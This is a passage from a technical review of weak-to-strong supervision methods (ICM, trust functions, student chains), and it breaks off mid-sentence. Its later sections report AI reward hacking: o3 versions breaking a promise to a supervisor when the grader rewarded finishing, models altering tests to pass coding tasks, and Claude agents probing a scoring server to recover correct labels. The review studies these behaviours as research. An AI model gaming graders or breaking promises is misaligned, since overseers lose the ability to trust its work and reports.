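| Passed through GPT-3.5 Turbo as an intermediate student | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Teacher's answers plus the student's own | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

(The scores are averages over the four teachers. The last row is a substitute for the confidence loss, which requires access to the student's training code.)

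Of the three, only rewriting did reasonably well on both content and style. On TruthfulQA, it taught as much style as the chain did and scored nearly twice as high on content.

Mathematics was a harder test because the teachers' errors there involve the skill the student is meant to learn. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on the teachers' solutions often made it worse than it was with no training. Training on rewritten solutions improved it on both GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH dataset. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from rewritten solutions.

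Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalisation has happened only if the student performs better than it did before training. This is often a stricter test than beating the teacher, and the PGR does not measure it.

### Errors that rewriting leaves behind

A year later, in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) asked whether any method could do better than rewriting. They used a more general version of the same framework and looked for consistent estimators, whose error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. Neither direct training on weak labels nor rewriting is consistent in this framework.

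Rewriting fails because the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept from its prompt. Let $q(k' \mid x)$ be the weight that concept $k'$ should have, and $P(k \mid x, k')$ the chance that the model infers $k$ when the demonstrations come from $k'$. The weight of concept $k$ in the rewritten labels is

$$\hat q(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, k').$$

If every demonstration is written in a pirate voice and the model infers "pirate" 95% of the time, 5% of the new labels will be in an ordinary voice. Relabelling more inputs does not change that share. The earlier bound accounts for this, because its second term shrinks only with more demonstrations in each prompt, and the length of a prompt is limited.

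Another procedure, which is consistent, first identifies the separate concepts in the strong model's outputs and in the weak teacher's. It then matches each weak concept to the most similar strong one, and combines the matched strong concepts using the weights found in the weak data. In the pirate example, the procedure would learn from the teacher's data to put all the weight on the pirate concept, and would take the concept itself from the strong model.

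This procedure requires writing a language model's output as a mixture of formulas of a known type and recovering every component from samples. Each weak concept must also be closer to its own counterpart than to any other. Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealised and doubt it would work for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

They tested a simple version on personas. They sorted the strong model's answers into clusters, picked the cluster closest to the weak teacher's answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on it. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas rewriting preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. Personas are easy to cluster because they are obvious from the wording, but right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem can look almost the same, so clustering might group them by topic instead of correctness.

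### Starting from random labels

Liu, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, labelled a training set without a teacher. They first gave a model demonstrations with random labels and had it label the whole set. They then took the inputs the model had classified most confidently for each label and used them as demonstrations in the next round. The main experiments ran for four rounds.

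For mathematics problems, the first demonstrations had their reasoning steps in the wrong order. The model solved each problem ten times, and its confidence was the share of solutions that reached the most common answer.

Even with random labels in the prompt, the model's first answers can be better than chance. If 60% of them are right overall but 80% of the most confident ones are, a second prompt built from the most confident answers will have 80% of its labels correct. Accuracy rose with confidence on the two datasets where Liu and colleagues checked.

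| Task (Llama 3 8B) | No demonstrations | Random or scrambled | Correct labels | Zero-to-strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 classification tasks, 4 demonstrations | 40.7 | 42.7 | 53.3 | 57.5 |
| 17 classification tasks, 16 demonstrations | 40.7 | 43.8 | 61.1 | 61.4 |
| Two tasks with 28 and 77 labels, 16 demonstrations | 21.4 | 2.5 | 29.1 | 33.4 |
| Two sets of mathematics word problems | 53.5 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 64.2 |

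(Classification scores are F1 averaged over the classes, and the mathematics scores are accuracies.)

Zero-to-strong surprisingly beats correct labels, but the comparison is uneven. The method picks its demonstrations from the whole training set, whereas the correctly labelled classification examples are a small sample drawn without regard to the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues did not report a test with correct labels on the selected examples, which would show how much of the advantage comes from selection. In mathematics with Mistral 7B, zero-to-strong reached 49.0%, below the 53.4% achieved with correct demonstrations.

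The starting demonstrations can be wrong, but they must be relevant to the question. When their reasoning was unrelated to the question, accuracy on GSM8K stayed below 4% in every round, although the model solved 44.3% of the problems with no demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues ran nine rounds on two datasets and found that extra rounds stopped helping fairly soon. The model's confidence in its chosen demonstrations rose steadily before levelling off, but their accuracy fluctuated and sometimes fell. If the model confidently mislabels a demonstration, the error can stay in the prompt and lead to similar mistakes.

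### Labels that predict one another

Zero-to-strong judges each label separately. Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, judges the whole set of labels together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a labelled dataset $D$ by how well a pretrained model can predict each label when it has all the others in its prompt:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}) - I(D).$$

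The penalty $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both labelled true. The constant $\alpha$ is usually 50. The penalty matters because a dataset with every label "true" is very easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for a task comparing chatbot replies, the method almost always gave every comparison the same label.

One example uses four statements: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Consistency requires exactly one of (1) and (2) to be true, and exactly one of (3) and (4). A model that understands "harmless" will readily pair (2) with (4), since someone who approves of honesty probably disapproves of cheating. Labelling (1) and (3) true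 would also be coherent, so only the model's existing understanding of the word favours the correct labels.

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and declines slowly. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. This lets the search recover from bad initial labels. Even when all eight were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

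Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels:

| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is a GSM8K solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is an answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 |

(The reference labels are correct answers for the first three tasks and one person's judgement per example for the last.)

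People judged only 60% of the blog posts correctly, so the method brought out an ability that the model could not have learned reliably from their labels.

In another test, Wen and colleagues prompted the model with labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random mistakes, and these mistakes did more harm than ICM's. By contrast, Burns and colleagues found that large students trained by small teachers overcame random errors more easily than systematic ones. The results may be compatible, because ICM's mistakes are probably ones the model would make anyway, so repeating them does little harm, while a random mistake contradicts something the model had right.

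The largest experiment trained a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. ICM labelled the 5,000 comparisons used for training. The reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels, but a chat assistant trained with it scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. The assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

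ICM can find only distinctions that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has no bearing on how the model rates poems.

### When the coherent labels are wrong

A more serious problem arises when the data contain a pattern that is easier for the model to predict than the truth. For example, a prompt might contain the following four claims and also mention which ones a person called Ana believes.

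| Claim | Labelled by truth | Labelled by Ana's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 347 × 286 = 99,242 | true | false |
| 347 × 286 = 98,242 | false | true |
| 518 × 473 = 245,014 | true | true |
| 518 × 473 = 244,014 | false | false |

Neither labelling contains a contradiction. In a large dataset with the same pattern, the model may be unsure of the arithmetic and predict each truthful label with a probability of 80%. Ana's belief is written in the prompt, so the model could predict each of Ana's labels with a probability of 99%. For every four claims, the truthful labelling scores $50 \times 4 \ln 0.8$, or about −44.6, and Ana's scores $50 \times 4 \ln 0.99$, or about −2.0. Ana's labelling scores much higher, although only half of its labels are correct.

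Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets of this kind in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Instead of running ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and repeatedly labels examples, using its own previous answers as demonstrations. They cite earlier work that found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested several classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input.

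In one dataset, a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution out of two for each mathematics problem, and performance fell. In another, the question in the prompt was whether a political statement was factually correct, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. No method consistently did well, and combining several helped only partly.

Canavan and colleagues also tested unbalanced data, such as training sets in which 99% or all of the computer scripts were safe. Zero-to-strong could be vulnerable to this imbalance because it takes equal numbers of demonstrations from each label. If the data contain no malicious scripts, any demonstrations labelled "malicious" would be safe scripts with the wrong label.

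*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as ways to find answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model. Such answers can be described briefly in terms of what the model has already learned, so searching for them favours simple rules and guards against overfitting. But "whatever Ana believes" is also a simple rule, so the search could favour it too. A few verified labels could show which rule is correct if they covered problems where the candidate rules disagree. In the example, one correct label for 347 × 286 would rule out Ana's labelling, while a label for 518 × 473 would not help.

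### Using the student's answer where it knows better

The remaining methods keep the teacher and try to detect its mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Hao Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) replaces the teacher's label with the student's own answer wherever the student probably knows the answer. The student is trained to estimate this probability, called P(IK) for "I know", using a record of which questions it gets right on ARC, a separate set of science questions with correct labels.

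If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Below that, it trains on the teacher's label after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions:

$$\text{new label} = 0.9 \times \text{teacher's label} + 0.1 \times \text{weighted average of nearby labels}.$$

Graph smoothing moves each of the teacher's labels towards an average of the labels on nearby questions, giving more weight to questions with more similar embeddings. If the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the nearby labels average 90%, the new label is 36%. Smoothing can never move a label by more than 10 percentage points, so it changes the teacher's verdict only in close cases.

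The results below are for a Qwen model of 1.8 billion parameters teaching one of 14 billion.

| Task | Teacher | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling | PGR, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 | 0.45 |

With the much weaker GPT-2 as teacher, the PGR was 0.65, 0.15 and 0.35.

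The selective method gained about 2.5 points over plain fine-tuning on each task, but not all of the gain came from choosing better labels. Hao Lang and colleagues also trained a student to predict P(IK) while keeping all the teacher's labels, and it gained 1.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points. Much of the improvement on SciQ and BoolQ may therefore come from the extra training on correctly labelled science questions.

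P(IK) also has to work on tasks that nobody has labelled. This is commonly measured by the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen question the student can answer above one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5. After training on ARC, the AUC was 0.89 on SciQ, which is also about science, and 0.64 on a harder common-sense task. On GSM8K, which tests mathematics, it was 0.48, no better than guessing. Hao Lang and colleagues describe these results as a degree of generalisation across tasks and difficulties, but that overstates the mathematics result.

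### Reading the teacher's hidden states

A trust function uses the teacher's internal state to estimate whether its label is right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi feed the teacher's last-layer activations at the final word of its answer to a small neural network. They train this network on questions with known answers, then use it to score the teacher's labels on new questions. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

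On multiple-choice questions, a trust function trained on the MMLU benchmark had an average AUC of 0.92 on five other benchmarks, and about 98% of the labels it kept were correct. In the table below, "random selection" means the same number of teacher labels, picked at random without filtering.

| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random selection | Trust filter | Correct labels | PGR, trust filter |
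|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 1.00 |
| AIME competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 0.97 |
| MATH, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 0.92 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 1.13 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 0.50 |

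The PGR overstates some of these results. On the multiple-choice questions, the student would have a PGR of 0.78 with no training and 0.97 with unfiltered labels, so the filter could add little. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery starting from the untrained student's score, which gives 87% for random selection and 101% for the filter. The clearest benefit is on MATH, where training on unfiltered labels slightly lowered Llama's score and training on filtered labels raised it by more than five points.

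In chess, the Qwen student did better with filtered labels than with correct ones, partly because the filter also changes which puzzles the student trains on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filter's choice of puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers. This changed fewer than 5% of the labels, and the student scored 43.6%. The correct labels in the table are for randomly chosen puzzles, and the student scored 39.9% with those. So the choice of puzzles accounts for most of the advantage, and training on correct labels for random puzzles isn't a true ceiling.

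The filter tends to select easier puzzles, but this doesn't explain the gain for large students. The 14-billion-parameter student scored only 35.9% with a random selection that had the same mix of difficulty.

### How many correct labels each method uses

| Method | Correct labels used in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Rewriting by the strong model | None for the rewriting, but the mathematics teachers first trained on correct solutions |
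| Zero-to-strong | None, but it needs the list of possible labels or the format of an answer |
| Internal Coherence Maximization | None, but it needs a rule for spotting contradictions |
| Selective weak-to-strong | A separate labelled dataset for P(IK), and up to 10,000 labels from the task itself to train the teacher |
| Trust functions | About 100,000 from MMLU for multiple choice, and 100 to 50,000 in a separate chess test |

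In the separate chess test, the trust function's AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The chess teachers also needed 10,000 labelled puzzles before they could write valid moves. Someone with 50,000 correct labels could simply train the student on them, and the correctly supervised chess students used that same number. Trust functions make more sense when the labels belong to a related task and the target task has none.

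The tasks must be closely related, however. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. Even within mathematics, when a function trained on the MATH dataset was applied to harder competition problems, about 69% of the solutions it kept were correct.

A user must also decide how many labels to keep. In the multiple-choice experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set this number by counting how many of the teacher's labels were correct, which is impossible without the answers. They suggest using a small set of verified examples instead. If $n$ of these score above some threshold and a share $\hat r$ of their labels are wrong, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the true share of wrong labels is at most

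$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If 5% of 600 verified examples are wrong and $\delta$ is 0.05, the limit on the error rate is 10%. In the chess test, a 10% limit meant keeping only 16% of the labels. The guarantee applies to a threshold chosen in advance, so trying many thresholds and picking the best weakens it.

### Chains of students

Burns and colleagues found that bootstrapping through a chain of larger and larger students helped in chess, but they expected simple chains alone would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

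Some arithmetic shows when a chain improves. Suppose a teacher is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs. Its student corrects a share $c$ of those mistakes and makes new ones on a share $d$ of the inputs that the teacher had right. The student's error is then

$$e' = (1 - c)\,e + d\,(1 - e).$$

If $c$ is 30% and $d$ is 5%, an error rate of 40% falls to 31% after one link and 25% after two, and eventually settles near 14%. If both are 10%, the error rate rises from 40% to 42% after one link and gradually approaches 50%. Real chains probably settle sooner, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be the hardest to correct.

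Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chain of Qwen3 models on chess puzzles, starting from the one with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Training labels | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, directly from the 0.6B teacher | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered, through the chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Filtered, directly from the 0.6B teacher | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered, through the chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |

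For the largest student, the chain added one point without filtering and about four with it. The same student scored 46.1% when trained on filtered labels from an 8-billion-parameter teacher outside the chain, so roughly half of the four points came from having a larger teacher at the last step.

The pirate experiment had the opposite result. Passing the labels through GPT-3.5 Turbo gave GPT-4o-mini a content score of 3.8 on TruthfulQA, about half the score from rewriting. The chess students began at 0%, so even flawed labels could teach them something. But GPT-4o-mini could already answer factual questions better than its teachers, and their mistakes mostly made its answers worse.

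The amount of training at each link in the chain also matters. With enough pseudo-labels, every student in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model would copy its teacher exactly, so the chain would never improve. If a student is overtrained in the way Oh and colleagues observed, the harm carries over to the next student.

Filtering can keep a chain improving if the filter uses information that the models lack. The chess dataset was large enough to provide known answers for training trust functions along the way, and those answers can reveal mistakes that a teacher makes confidently. Zero-to-strong relies only on the model's own confidence, which may be why it stops improving after a few rounds.

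## Supervision by evaluators less capable than the model

The chess filters learned to recognise bad labels by training on puzzles with known solutions. Nobody has such solutions for work that no expert can fully check, such as a long safety argument or a million lines of unfamiliar code. People who train a model on such work can rely only on their own judgement, so they play the role of the weak teacher.

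Researchers disagree about how well this can work. In an August 2026 debate recorded in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions would be unable to align superhuman models. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

### What imperfect labels have to do

The hopeful argument is that a strong model already has the ability its supervisors want, so imperfect labels only need to elicit it. The model should then use that ability even where the labels were wrong or missing.

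The claim about ability has fairly good support, since Burns and colleagues found that five weak labels in a large model's prompt could work as well as plain fine-tuning. They warn that superhuman abilities might be harder to draw out.

It is less clear that the student will learn the correct rule from the labels. The rules "answer correctly" and "answer as the evaluator would" agree wherever the evaluator is right. Where the evaluator is wrong, the label fits only the second rule, because the label is the evaluator's answer. The labels alone therefore never favour the correct rule. The student can adopt it only if it is easier to learn, or if the evaluator's mistakes are too irregular to predict.

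The last part of the argument is that the student will carry the ability over to new inputs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested this with reward models. It trained students on weak labels in one domain, had them judge replies in another, and compared them with a strong model trained on correct labels in the new domain. The table divides the students' shortfall into two parts, in percentage points of accuracy.

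| Training method | Lost by changing domain, even with correct labels | Lost by using weak labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
| Confidence-based | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| SEAM | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 |
| ANCHOR | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

In the domain where it trained, the ANCHOR student beat the model given correct labels by 0.11 points on average. Someone who tested it only there would conclude that weak supervision had done no harm. Most of the loss in the new domain came from the change of domain, so better weak labels would not have removed it. *Trust Functions* cites earlier work in which weak labels did more damage, with confidently wrong labels destabilising the student's training altogether when the inputs changed.

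### Two evaluators who are wrong equally often

Suppose two people each label 1,000 true-or-false statements about physics. The statements fall into 100 groups of ten. Statements in the same group are so similar that they have the same correct answer, and the student model always treats them alike.

One evaluator knows the subject but carelessly mislabels two statements in every group. The other is careful but thinks that heavy objects fall faster than light ones even in a vacuum. The careful evaluator mislabels every statement in the twenty groups that depend on this point and labels all the others correctly.

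| | Careless evaluator | Evaluator with a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Student's disagreement with the evaluator | 20% | 0% |
| Student's error rate | 0% | 20% |

As with the film reviews, the student corrects scattered mistakes, which have correct neighbours, but learns mistakes that fill whole groups. The student with the worse answers agrees perfectly with its evaluator, so judging the students by agreement would make it look better.

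Hiring more evaluators reduces the effect of independent mistakes, but not of shared misconceptions. If five people each make independent mistakes on 20% of statements, a majority vote is wrong on about 6%. If a shared misconception leads all five to make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong on 20%.

Many real misconceptions are common but not universal. Suppose evaluators get 60% of the statements about falling objects wrong, scattered evenly through the twenty groups, and everything else right, for an overall error rate of 12%. The student learns the majority answer in each group, so it gets every statement about falling objects wrong and has an error rate of 20%. If the evaluators had got 40% of those statements wrong instead, the student would have made no mistakes. When the evaluators' error rate on a topic is near 50%, a small change in that rate can determine whether the student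 corrects their errors or extends them to the whole topic.

A stronger student may find correctly labelled neighbours for such mistakes, as it may for sarcastic reviews. For example, an evaluator who has seen the film of an astronaut dropping a hammer and a feather on the Moon may label that case correctly, and a student that knows some physics may treat the other vacuum cases as the same problem. One correct label would rarely outweigh two hundred wrong ones, but a misconception that people apply inconsistently should be easier to correct than one they apply everywhere.

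### Choosing a supervisor by the errors it passes on

An organisation with several possible supervisors might pick the most accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this can be the wrong choice. They study students that learn numerical scores by a linear rule, and the simplest case is a student that can represent some patterns and not others. Split a supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part it cannot, $e_{\text{out}}$. If $A$ is the squared error the student would have with correct labels, then

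$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2.$$

The student learns the supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. For example, one supervisor's scores might depend heavily on the time of day, which is not in the student's input text, while another supervisor's scores might be slightly but consistently biased towards long answers. With $A = 0.5$, the numbers could be as follows.

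| Supervisor | Error the student can represent | Error it cannot | Supervisor's total | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by time of day | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Biased towards long answers | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |

The supervisor with two and a half times the other's error produces a student with a third of the error of the other's student. Li and Cai give their own example, in which the supervisors' average squared error is fixed at 5 and the student's error is either 3 or 6, depending on which errors the student can represent.

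Comparing the supervisors' labels does not reveal which situation applies, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Li and Cai show this with three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each of which is randomly 1 or −1. The student can use only $u$ and $z$. A supervisor gives the score $2u + z + v$, so the student learns $2u + z$. The correct score could be $\tfrac12 u + v$ or its negative:

- If it is $\tfrac12 u + v$, the supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training makes things worse.
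- If it is $-\tfrac12 u - v$, the supervisor's is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training helps.

The inputs, the supervisor's scores and the student are the same in both cases. Li and Cai add a second supervisor, who is better than the first in one case and worse in the other, so the unlabelled data don't show which supervisor to prefer.

A small number of correct labels can be enough to choose a good mixture of supervisors. For a fixed linear student learning from a mixture of $m$ supervisors, the expected excess error from using $n$ correct labels to choose the mixture is at most $v^2(m-1)/n$, where $v^2$ is an upper bound on the average squared size of a label. With five supervisors, labels of 1 or −1 and a hundred correct labels, this limit is 0.04. The number of labels needed grows with the number of supervisors but not with the size of the student's representation.

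The theory covers squared error and linear students, and all the experiments use synthetic data. In one set of simulated supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors differ in this way. Still, the result is a reason to look at what evaluators get wrong as well as how often they are wrong.

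### A student that can predict its evaluator

A model that can represent an error is close to being able to predict it, and a capable model may predict people's errors very well. With the evaluator who has the misconception about falling objects, a student that answers correctly and allows for a 20% chance of a wrong label has an average cross-entropy of about 0.50 per statement. A student that has worked out the evaluator's view can give each label a probability of 95%, which lowers the cross-entropy to about 0.05. Over a thousand statements, training strongly favours the student that predicts the evaluator.

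The careless evaluator offers no such advantage. A student cannot predict random slips, so 0.50 is about the best it can do, and it can achieve that by answering correctly. A model that becomes better at predicting people therefore becomes more likely to learn their regular mistakes, while random ones remain harmless.

The same incentive exists in reinforcement learning, where a grader, often an automatic program, scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had come to follow the grader at the expense of users and developers. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

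This is hard to measure by stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer it expects the testers to like. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set of documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a list in Python and users prefer another. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences swapped.

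Changing both preferences is necessary. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a model that served users might infer that users shared it. Let $R_1$ be how often the model uses a style when the grader rewards it and users oppose it, and $R_2$ how often it does so when users favour it and the grader opposes it. The measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

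It is zero if the grader and the users count equally and positive if the grader counts for more.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to favour the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the grader-favouring and leadership-favouring versions on all four coding tests. On three of the four, it classed the user-favouring version as leaning slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already leaned that way.

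They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence rose as training went on, while the balance between users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

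| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the measure above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents. The 9% rate is more striking, because it means this version could keep its promises but did so mainly when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. A test that involved falsifying reports gave a similar result.

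Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, which they learned to pass by altering the tests. On short Python tasks, the grader's average influence on list-writing style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the version of gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in the version of Kimi K2.5.

This evidence is limited because the trend comes from one training run and most of the tasks were short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The study shows that a model can come to track its evaluator, which is the step in the hopeful argument most in doubt. But none of the models learned from a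 weak teacher's labels, so the study doesn't show how often weak-to-strong training produces this tracking.

More training may not remove the problem. When the grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers give the same answers and receive the same scores, so training doesn't favour either. When their answers differ because the grader is wrong, training favours the model that follows the grader.

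### Automated research on weak supervision

In Anthropic's experiment of April 2026, AI agents tried to beat the PGR of 0.23 that Wen and colleagues had reached after seven days of tuning four earlier methods by hand. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was predicting chat preferences.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each had its own computing environment, a vague starting direction, and access to a forum for sharing results and a remote server that scored its predictions. They reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000. Without separate starting directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.

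Wen and colleagues describe several of the methods the agents found.

| Method | PGR | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | 0.93 | Finds a direction in the student's hidden states that separates better replies from worse ones, then adjusts the adapter so that swapping the two replies reverses the answer |
| Label correction | 0.78 | Estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and combines its labels with the student's own preferences |
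| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's representation |
| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | Trains first on the labels the teacher is surest of, then on all of them |
| Learnability smoothing | 0.62 | Softens the labels of examples on which the student's loss barely falls during training |

The method with a PGR of 0.93 relies heavily on what the student already represents. It uses the weak labels to determine which end of the direction means "better", to help weight the examples, and as targets for a short first round of training. The last stage uses no labels. The method's high score supports the idea that weak labels can point to an ability the student already has.

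The overlap method favours a label if similar examples have the same label and the student's representation predicts it. This would remove many of the careless evaluator's slips, but wrong labels on statements about falling objects would pass both checks, because the evaluator with the misconception labels those statements consistently.

Two of the methods were also tested on other tasks, with new settings but no other changes. According to Anthropic, the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 on judging code, and the code score was still twice the best from human tuning. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own answers before training, which were much less accurate for code.

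The label-correction method produced weaker results on a production model. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using a set of preferences about helpfulness, the gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because they asked the model for its preferences as a single-letter choice between A and B.

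The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.
- Some agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the version with the best test score, and used it to train the next version.
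- Some used the scoring server to recover correct labels. If an agent changes one prediction and the score rises, the new prediction is right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries, but the agents could submit unlimited predictions, so even honest attempts benefited from repeated feedback on the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the scores on mathematics and code are better evidence that the methods work. Even in mathematics and code, tests on harder problems did not expose every trick, because some of the patterns the agents exploited also appeared in those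 problems.

The agents were far more capable than either Qwen model, and the scoring server evaluated them. Wherever agents could raise their score by doing something the researchers did not intend, some did. Neither patches to the environment nor any practical limit on submissions stopped this.

### Measuring success without correct answers

Every improvement in the April experiment depended on correct answers stored on the server, because calculating PGR requires them. The evaluator's own labels can't replace those answers. If they were the answer key, the evaluator would score 100% by definition, and a student that corrected one of the evaluator's mistakes would be marked wrong.

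*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about using AI agents for alignment research. Much of that work involves judgements that people cannot reliably check, so human approval does not show that a result is right. When reviewers make the same errors, those errors can pass unnoticed and contribute to the release of a misaligned model. One option is to train on easier tasks and rely on generalisation to the hard ones, but this requires predicting how the model will generalise, since nobody can score the hard tasks directly.

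Researchers can at least practise weak supervision on problems with known solutions. They hide the solutions from the evaluator and the student, train the student, and only then check the results. The April experiment used this method, except that its scoring was unlimited.

A follow-up in August 2026 hid more. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. The agents received scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure but never saw the test questions. A further benchmark stayed hidden altogether, in files that the operating system kept out of the agents' reach. The score for each benchmark was

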